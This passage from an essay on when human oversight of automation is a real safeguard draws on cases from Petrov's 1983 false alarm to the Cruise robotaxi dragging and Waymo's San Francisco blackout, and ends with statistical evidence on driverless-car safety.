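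A person's check is most useful when the machine has no access to the evidence, such as a view from the window or a phone call, or when the comparison software is itself at fault, as it was here. The person also needs time. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, compared five accidents, including Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX crashes. They concluded that experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions, and that time pressure and heavy workload may make responses worse. They call their observations somewhat speculative, and the FAA had picked the five cases. But an effect of time pressure is plausible, since the Qantas crew was at 37,000 feet and the MAX crews were close to the ground from the start.

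### Aims that nobody has ranked

On 27 December 1991 a Scandinavian Airlines jet took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and wrecked both engines. The aircraft came out of the clouds about 300 metres up, and the captain chose to land in a small field ahead because he could not reach a larger one. On the way down he turned 25 degrees to avoid houses beyond the field, and let the aircraft brush the treetops to slow it. The aircraft broke into three pieces, but everyone aboard survived.

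The turn required weighing the passengers' safety against that of people on the ground, in a few seconds and with no rule to follow. Designers can rank such aims beforehand, as the Auto GCAS team did, though some would say that only a person should make such a choice. Designers have months to decide, they can consult the people affected, and others can criticise the result. A simple instruction to steer away from buildings would probably have produced the same turn. When a decision must be made in seconds, leaving it to the operator may only hide the organisation's failure to decide beforehand.

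The case for leaving a decision to a person is stronger when there is time and the ranking of the options depends on details of the situation. Suppose a power shortage on a freezing night forces a grid operator to disconnect one of three districts within half an hour. One has a hospital, another has many elderly residents, and the third has a water-pumping station. The operator can phone the hospital to ask whether its generator works, and can explain the decision afterwards. A program with a fixed ranking would do worse unless somebody had already connected it to the generator.

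### Actions that cannot be undone

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false and did not pass it on as an attack.

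According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov's reasons drew on information that the satellite system did not use. He expected a real attack to involve many more than five missiles. He also doubted the new satellites, and the ground radar he trusted more showed nothing. The radar could see missiles only once they had risen over the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. Petrov could relax only about 23 minutes later, when real missiles would already have landed, according to an article in the National Security Archive.

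An invented example shows why his doubt was reasonable. Suppose the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and never misses a real attack, which comes on one night in 100,000. The system is right on 99.9 percent of nights, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Someone who forgets how rare attacks are will take an alarm as near-certain proof of an attack because the system is so accurate.

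Petrov lacked the authority to do what he did. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), says that under the protocols of Petrov's training he should have reported the launches up the chain of command. A different officer might have obeyed, so the Soviet design had no safeguard at this point except Petrov's willingness to break its rules. It is also uncertain whether he prevented a war. DePastino, writing for a veterans' group, says the report would have gone from Petrov to headquarters, to the general staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would have had to approve a strike. Someone at any of these stages might have had the same doubts.

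The fact that an action cannot be undone is not enough to justify keeping a person in the loop, because doing nothing may be just as final. Inflating an airbag is irreversible, but so is the death of a passenger whose airbag did not inflate. The choice should depend on whether waiting keeps the options open. If the attack had been real, Petrov's delay would have left the Soviet leaders with minutes less warning, but they would still have had missiles on submarines. If they had launched in response to a false alarm, nothing could have reversed it. In such a case, taking a second look does little harm compared with the error it might prevent.

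The second check can also be automated. Designers could have required radar to confirm a satellite warning before the system raised any alarm, which would have been more dependable than relying on an officer to be sceptical. A person then adds protection against errors that affect both sensors or come from the rule for combining them. Even that small addition is worth having when the possible loss is a nuclear war, but it is worth much less when the irreversible act is scrapping a batch of faulty parts.

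### One fault across a fleet

Suppose that 1,000 human drivers and 1,000 driverless cars each crash, on average, once in 10,000 hours. Together, the human drivers have a crash about every ten hours, and the emergency services can cope. If the driverless cars' crashes all come from one shared fault, such as a bad map update, there may be none for 10,000 hours and then 1,000 at once, and no city has that many ambulances waiting.

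Aircraft do sometimes share software faults. The defect behind the Qantas dives was in the software of both the A330 and the A340, and MCAS brought down two 737 MAX aircraft within five months. Pilots can help keep a fleet flying until a fault is fixed. When engineers find an error in an aircraft's software, the authorities notify crews, who work around it. An aircraft without pilots may have to stay on the ground until engineers have written and tested a fix.

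When a fleet of vehicles shares a fault, one repair can fix them all, whereas a lesson that one driver learns does little for the others. People can share faults too. The operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same mistake with the emergency cooling 18 months apart. Putting an operator in every vehicle is also an expensive way to protect against shared faults. A company can instead try each update on a few vehicles first, run different software in the backup system, and give a small team the power to halt the fleet. These measures rely on people, but they don't need a person in the control loop of each vehicle.

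### Telling a real safeguard from a nominal one

An organisation can cite any of these conditions to justify keeping a supervisor who could not help. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person formally reviews the machine but has no practical capacity for independent judgement. They argue that a reviewer needs time, expertise, evidence, authority and protection from the organisation. Petrov had little protection, and the National Park Service contrasts his decision's benefit to humanity with its effect on his career.

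Their article has no data on how common such oversight is, but it suggests measuring the average review time per case, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers detect, and how often reviewers override the machine or escalate a case.

Review time is the quickest thing to check. A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper review takes six minutes, the reviewer has time for only 80 and approves the other 320 without one.

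Override rates are harder to interpret, as with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI's findings. If a machine errs in 1 percent of cases, two reviewers could each override 1 percent, one choosing almost exactly the cases that are wrong and the other choosing at random. Their override rates would be the same, but if 100 errors were planted among their cases, the first would find most of them and the second about one. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, as staged failures do.

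In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review works when a machine produces a limited output, such as a risk score, and the person judges it against context that the machine lacks. Review fails when the machine writes a whole analysis, because finding an error means redoing the analysis, which takes the time the machine was meant to save. Petrov's check was of the first kind, since he could tell that five missiles were too few for a real attack without recomputing the satellite data.

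Relins and Birks go too far in calling review of such analyses incoherent, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a controller can see that a proposed route crosses a closed runway without having to plan a better route. Their argument holds for answers that are not much easier to check than to find, so an assessor should establish which kind the machine produces.

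Many organisations reserve careful review for high-stakes decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend automating low-risk actions, requiring human confirmation for medium-risk ones and independent verification for high-risk ones. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on how people eventually use an output. A summary of a police report looks routine, but a supervisor may use it to decide whether a child is in danger. Sorting by risk can still work if the assessor traces each output through to the last decision that relies on it.

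Some supervisors have the knowledge but cannot act on it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that being in control requires a working control loop that can handle whatever disturbs it. The Qantas crew had no such loop during the two seconds of the first dive, when they were a safeguard in name only. They regained one afterwards and were a real safeguard for the landing.

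### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should answer these questions separately for each situation in which the person is supposed to help. If the person lacks the information, time, skill or authority to help in a situation, the assessor should not count that person as a safeguard there.

1. What exactly would go wrong, and why would the machine not notice?
2. What would the person know that the machine does not?
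3. How long would they have, and how long have people in this job taken in tests?
4. When did they last handle something like it, in service or in a simulator?
5. Can they stop or reverse the action, and what happens to them if they stop it wrongly?
6. If nobody acts, what is lost, and does waiting keep the options open?
7. Has anyone ranked the aims that might conflict?
8. How many machines could have the same fault on the same day, and who can halt them all?
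9. What share of planted errors does the person catch, and how many correct actions do they reverse?
10. Would another sensor, a clearer rule or a slower release of updates protect people as well?

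## Planning for the cases the machine cannot handle

An operator on board is usually the last resort when automation fails, so engineers who remove the operator have to provide substitutes. The machine needs a way to detect that it has left its operating envelope, sensors that can check one another, and a safe state to move to. Many systems also have *remote assistance*, in which people at a distance respond to the machine's requests for guidance without steering it continuously. Whether the operator can be removed often depends on the safe state, because the other substitutes mostly help the machine reach or leave it.

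### Detecting trouble

Some limits of an operating envelope are easy to check. A driverless taxi can compare its position with a map of the streets where it may drive, and measure how hard it is raining. It is harder for a machine to detect that it has misread a scene, because it may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Engineers therefore have it compare independent sensors and check whether its movements have the expected effect. If a car's wheels spin when the software commands an acceleration, the software can detect a problem even if it cannot identify the cause.

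The number of sensors a system needs depends on what it can do when they disagree. Two sensors can reveal a fault but not which one is faulty. That is enough for a train, which can stop whenever they disagree. It is also enough for the redesigned MCAS, because a 737 MAX can fly safely with MCAS off. A flight control computer that has to keep working needs at least three sensors, so that two can outvote the third.

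Extra sensors add less protection than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. But if 5 percent of failures have a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a shared software error, both fail on about one trip in 20,000. Adding a second sensor of the same kind does little to prevent these shared failures, so designers often use different kinds, such as cameras and radar.

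### How far away the safe state is

| System | Safe state | Time needed to reach it | What can make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | Stopped on the track | Under a minute | Fire in a tunnel |
| Nuclear reactor | Shut down and cooled | Seconds to shut down, but cooling must continue | Loss of pumps or water |
| Driverless taxi | Parked out of traffic | Seconds to minutes | A busy lane, a flood, a person under the car |
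| Airliner | On the ground at an airport | Minutes to hours | Bad weather, a closed runway |

A train can reach a safe state more easily than a car or an airliner because it can brake to a stop while the signalling keeps the next train away. This helps explain why driverless metro lines opened in Kobe and Lille in the early 1980s, decades before driverless taxis, and why airliners still carry two pilots. Metros also run on closed tracks with few surprises, which is probably another reason.

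The longer a vehicle takes to reach a safe state, the more it depends on its backup. Suppose that the main control system of a train or an aircraft fails once in 100,000 hours, and that the backup fails once in 1,000 hours of use. If the train takes one minute to stop, both systems will fail before it stops about once in 6 billion hours. If the aircraft takes three hours to land, both will fail before it lands about once in 33 million hours, or 180 times as often. To match the train, the aircraft would need a backup 180 times as reliable, or more backups.

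A stopped train is usually in a safe state, but there are exceptions. In 1972 a Japanese night train caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long, and the crew stopped it there, as the rules required. Thirty people died. The railway later changed its rules so that a burning train keeps going until it is out of the tunnel.

### A safe state that did harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while moving to reach its safe state. The times below come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, in which the engineer Philip Koopman (2024) reconstructed the accident from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

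| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A car with a human driver hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.2 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
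| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip by slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The Cruise robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by braking when she entered its lane. Pulling over after the collision was a planned response. According to NHTSA's recall record, Cruise's software either pulled out of traffic or stayed still after a collision, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. Consultants found that the car pulled over because the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports. The car did not need to move because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept the software from detecting this, according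 to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The software had braked hard because it detected an unidentified object that it treated as a possible person. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it drove on without allowing for the possibility that someone was there. Several sensors had evidence of her presence, and one camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never linked this evidence to the collision. The check on wheel slip helped more, although it involved no understanding of the scene, because without it the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

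Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short. Koopman suspects that the designers had the car pull over immediately partly because earlier Cruise cars had been criticized for blocking traffic. If so, a design meant to prevent frequent traffic blockages made a rare accident worse.

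Koopman also argues that a safety driver on board would have prevented the dragging. This is likely, since a driver who felt the wheel go over something would probably have kept the brake on. But a rule that the car must stay still after hitting anything that might be a person would have had the same effect, without relying on anyone's attention.

Cruise's remote staff had seen the collision, but there is no sign that anyone at the company called the emergency services. A bystander called them. Cruise first classed the collision as minor, and its crisis team in San Francisco did not clearly establish until 3:45 the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to Cruise, California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because the state held that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later ceased operations.

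Carmakers call a driverless car's safe state a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the safest option. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who has campaigned for a minimum standard, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not be classed as level 4.

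How safe it is to stop also depends on how many cars stop and for how long. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The doors opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. In July, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco used up their batteries and then blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026).

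### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is meant to get a stopped car moving again or keep it from stopping. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car sends a question to a remote agent when its driving software is uncertain. The agent looks at the scene and suggests an answer, which the software can accept or reject. Agents do not watch cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent.

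A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad. A car at 25 mph covers 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the delay would matter if agents steered. It matters much less when the car is stationary, although the software has to check the scene again before acting on an agent's answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports how seven American companies answered the senator's questions. All seven said that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote agents. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. Software can reject advice only if it has evidence against it, and a car that asks for help often lacks it. None of the companies would disclose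 how often their staff intervene, which outsiders would need to know to work out how many agents a fleet requires.

Nobody drives a Waymo taxi, but an agent is in the loop for any decision on which the car waits for an answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the cars first send a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

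The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the outage record in Smart Cities Dive (2025), and the mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprinted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's outage becomes significant, and peaks about two hours later at some 130,000 customers |
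| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |
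| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The first hours went well. Then a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. The spike came at about sunset, which may have made junctions harder to judge, though that is speculation.

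Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some news reports were wrong to describe 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the company had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

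The effect on emergency services was worse than these percentages suggest. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the state regulator in January that the event had, in its view, raised no safety or reliability issues that called for new rules. It apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March.

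Outsiders disagreed about what had gone wrong. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that several first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, the engineer who wants to keep people for uncertain situations, said the case was not rare, since "California loses power all the time". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings calls for federal rules requiring backup remote staff.

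William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew the opposite conclusion, that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the human check. The two views are compatible, since either more agents or fewer questions would have shortened the queue. The better choice depends on how often an agent's answer changes what the car would have done. If agents approve 999 of every 1,000 proposed crossings, the check prevents few errors and may not be worth the delay. If they refuse one in ten, it probably is. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how often agents change the outcome, because it includes an unknown number that an agent approved.

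### Why the queue grew so fast

A sensible staffing level can fail within minutes. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each sends its agents one question an hour. An answer takes one minute, so 25 agents can answer 1,500 questions an hour, 50 percent more than they receive.

This margin is generous if the cars send questions independently of one another. The number of questions would then typically vary by about 32 from one hour to the next, and the company would almost never receive 1,500.

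Now the traffic lights fail, and every car sends questions five times as often. Agents receive 5,000 questions an hour and answer 1,500, so the backlog starts to grow by 3,500 an hour.

The backlog cannot grow at that rate for long, because a car that is waiting asks nothing new. If Q cars are waiting, the other 1,000 − Q ask five questions an hour each, and the queue stops growing when:

5 × (1,000 − Q) = 1,500

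This gives Q = 700, so once the queue has settled, 700 of the 1,000 cars are standing in the street, and each waits 28 minutes for a one-minute answer. The queue reaches half that length within about eight minutes. The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing.

| Change | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 28 minutes |
| 50 agents instead of 25 | 400 | 8 minutes |
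| Answers take 30 seconds | 400 | 8 minutes |
| Only 500 cars on the road | 200 | 8 minutes |
| Cars ask one-fifth as often | Almost none | Almost none |

Doubling the staff still leaves 400 cars in the way. Keeping up takes at least 84 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of questions works much better than adding staff.

The design rule is to plan for the event that makes all the machines need help at once, because average demand is almost no guide to it. Either enough people must be available for that event, or the machine must be able to do something safe when nobody answers. Relying on average demand treats requests for help as independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two sensors that can ice up together. The event may also affect the people who answer. The blackout reached Waymo's own sites, and an earthquake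 could cut the mobile network as well.

Waymo's real figures suggest that staffing was not the whole problem. If 70 agents had been on duty in December, as in February, and each answer had taken a minute, they could have answered a question about each of the 7,000 crossings in 100 minutes. The delays may have arisen because the requests arrived together, answers took longer, or agents were also busy with cars in other cities. Smith suggests that companies may also be poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could leave a whole street waiting for one car at the front.

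### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it said after the blackout that it was adapting them to its current size. It can now notify cars of a blackout in their region. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner.

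Waymo thus removed the agent from one decision under one condition. The company now makes a single decision for the region instead of thousands of approvals. This is a better use of human judgement, because whether the power is out across a district is one question, and people have time to answer it. The safety of this approach depends on how well the cars handle four-way stops by themselves, especially when human drivers ignore the rule.

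The change deals only with dark signals. In November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams. The company paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Listing shared emergencies one at a time leaves the fleet exposed to any that nobody has listed yet.

More general protection starts with deciding what the car does when no answer comes. Waymo's cars were following a consent rule, but a car that waits for an answer at a junction can block it. After 30 seconds at a dark junction, the car could instead turn into a side street and park, if it can do so safely. The company can also limit the number of cars on the road to what its agents could support in a crisis, which is 300 in the example. Waymo did suspend rides, but almost an hour after the requests spiked. It told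 the city that it had wanted to let passengers finish their trips.

Emergency crews need a way to reach somebody who can move a car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a California law that required companies to provide, by July 2026, a phone line that connects crews to a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes waited more than 100 times as long. The line needs its own staff, because the same event produces both the crews' calls and the cars' requests for help.

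Companies can test this in advance. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies, and Koopman and Cummings want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. The queue example supports tying the test to fleet size. With 100 cars and the same 25 agents, a fivefold spike brings 500 questions an hour against a capacity of 1,500, and hardly any car has to wait. A company could pass that test, grow to 1,000 cars without adding agents, and then block a city's streets in a similar spike.

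## Gathering enough evidence to remove the person

A simulated emergency can show whether a company can handle a crisis. Whoever removes the operator also needs to know how often the machine will injure someone in normal operation, and the safer the machine is, the longer it has to run before anyone can estimate that rate.

### What a clean record shows

A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 activations has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a machine fails any less often. Its chance of getting through 3,000 is only about 5 percent. This is the basis of the *rule of three*: after n activations, hours or miles without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

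In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans were then suffering 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show that it was no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. If anyone dies during the test, the distance grows:

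| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Showing that a fleet is slightly better than people takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. Large improvements are easier to prove. A fleet that was really 80 percent safer would have about an 87 percent chance of passing the test at 578 million miles.

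Assessing more common harms takes fewer miles. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough evidence that a system matches that rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could do enough test-driving before release to prove its cars safe in terms of deaths. Waymo's cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week, almost ten times as much as the fleet of 100 test cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined, but the company drove those miles after removing the driver. The best evidence for removing a person usually comes after the person has been removed, so the decision to take the risk of collecting that evidence has to rest on weaker evidence.

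### Waymo's record and its benchmark

Waymo publishes crash rates for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody at the wheel. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes that involved | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
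| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row amounts to about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so any serious doubt must concern whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a fleet operator counts only its own vehicles, while an average police-reported crash involves 1.8. Mixing the two measures would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

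The researchers then weight the benchmark by location, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. If human drivers have 0.4 serious crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 0.1 in its suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, their average is 0.25. A taxi fleet that does 80 percent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 0.34.

The benchmark also needs correcting for unreported crashes. US regulators estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas Waymo must report every alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the benchmark for crashes with any injury, but not the 0.21 benchmark for serious crashes or the airbag figure. Without the correction, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 percent.

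The traffic estimates are annual averages, so the researchers still cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. A crash also counts as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and Waymo marks the case as unknown when it cannot get the report.

### What outside researchers found

The most thorough independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so they read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes, including doubtful cases. This was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 35 percent lower than that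 of human drivers in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, where the estimate depended on only two crashes.

The two analyses differ most in their estimates of the human crash rate. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS researchers put it at 1.27 per million miles and Waymo puts it at 6.71. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area around the city and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's figure is corrected for them and gives most weight to the streets its cars use. Each choice is defensible, but with a fivefold gap between the benchmarks, "82 percent fewer" is not a precise measurement. Waymo's cars still have about half as many injury crashes per mile when Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is compared with the IIHS benchmark, although that comparison is unfavourable to Waymo and mixes different years.

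Part of the advantage comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that the IIHS researchers counted. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the car drives better. The airbag figures largely avoid this problem because airbags deploy in empty Waymo cars too.

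Most companies do not publish their mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crash types, which can be done for every operator. Crashes with no other vehicle involved, and crashes in which one car turned across another's path, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. A different mix of crashes does not show that driverless cars crash less often, but it fits the pattern that the IIHS researchers found.

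Waymo's employees write its crash reports, measure its mileage and co-write many of the studies. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on data the company controls. Waymo points out that anyone can download its crash and location data. The IIHS researchers could do their own analysis from federal crash reports, but they still had to take the mileage from Waymo.

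Jang's work suggests that it matters who writes the crash reports. A language model read the operators' crash descriptions without seeing the coded record of where the vehicles made contact. It recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the contact points indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The operators' wording probably misled the model, and could also mislead a human reader.

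Critics' figures need checking too. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reported that Waymo's cars had serious crashes 1.5 times as often as New York's for-hire drivers. They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). A comparison with professional drivers would still be useful, but Waymo says no public data on those drivers' crashes and mileage are good enough.

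### Deaths, sober drivers and new places

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles was a worse rate than the American average of one death in about 80 million. A human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in both crashes, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). With only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one-sixth of the average to more than four times it. If those were the only fatal crashes in the five areas through June 2026, the rate would now be one in 136 million miles, which is better than average.

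A local benchmark helps a little. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in fatal crashes about six times in 271 million miles. Two instead of six is encouraging, but average drivers would do that well by luck about 6 percent of the time. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the comparison because Dallas is not one of the five areas. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that an SUV had hit the man first. Philip Koopman, the engineer who reconstructed the Cruise accident, estimates that a clear comparison on deaths will take about 2 billion miles.

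The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or texting. That is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if driverless taxis replaced today's traffic, but someone choosing between a machine and a careful driver needs a stricter one. Kalra and Paddock report that 41 percent of fatal crashes involved alcohol, 10 percent distraction and 2.5 percent fatigue. If the same shares apply to serious crashes, and careful drivers would avoid all of these crashes, the benchmark falls from 0.21 to about 0.10, still roughly nine times Waymo's rate. For deaths, the stricter benchmark would raise the required mileage from 275 million to about 590 million.

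A record from one place is weaker evidence about another. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 with no serious-injury crash. At the benchmark rate, average drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance, and would have none about 15 percent of the time. The city's figures for airbags and injuries are already strong enough to rule out luck, so a first judgment about a new city need not wait for data on deaths. But none of the five areas gets much snow, so their records are weaker evidence about snowy winters in Denver, where Waymo planned to open to the public by the end of 2026.

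A driving record from city streets, however long, also cannot settle whether driverless cars are ready for freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a series of incidents, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Waymo's record does not show that other companies' cars are safe either.

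The crash record also does not show how the cars would perform without their remote agents. It covers the cars and agents working together, so a company that cut its remote staff could not rely on the same figures. Cummings has argued that a safety claim is incomplete without details of the agents' help.

### Removing the person in stages

No test before release can prove that deaths will be rare, so developers remove the person gradually, exposing the machine to more of the real world at each stage.

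| Stage | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Performance in rare and dangerous situations | Whatever the simulator represents badly |
| Running silently beside a person | Needless activations and missed dangers in real conditions | What would have followed if the machine had acted |
| Safety operator on board | How other people respond to the machine | What would have happened without the operator |
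| Limited service without an operator | The actual rate of harm | Conditions outside the limits, and very rare harms |

Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused all of these crashes, the simulations could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause, such as dragging a pedestrian while pulling over.

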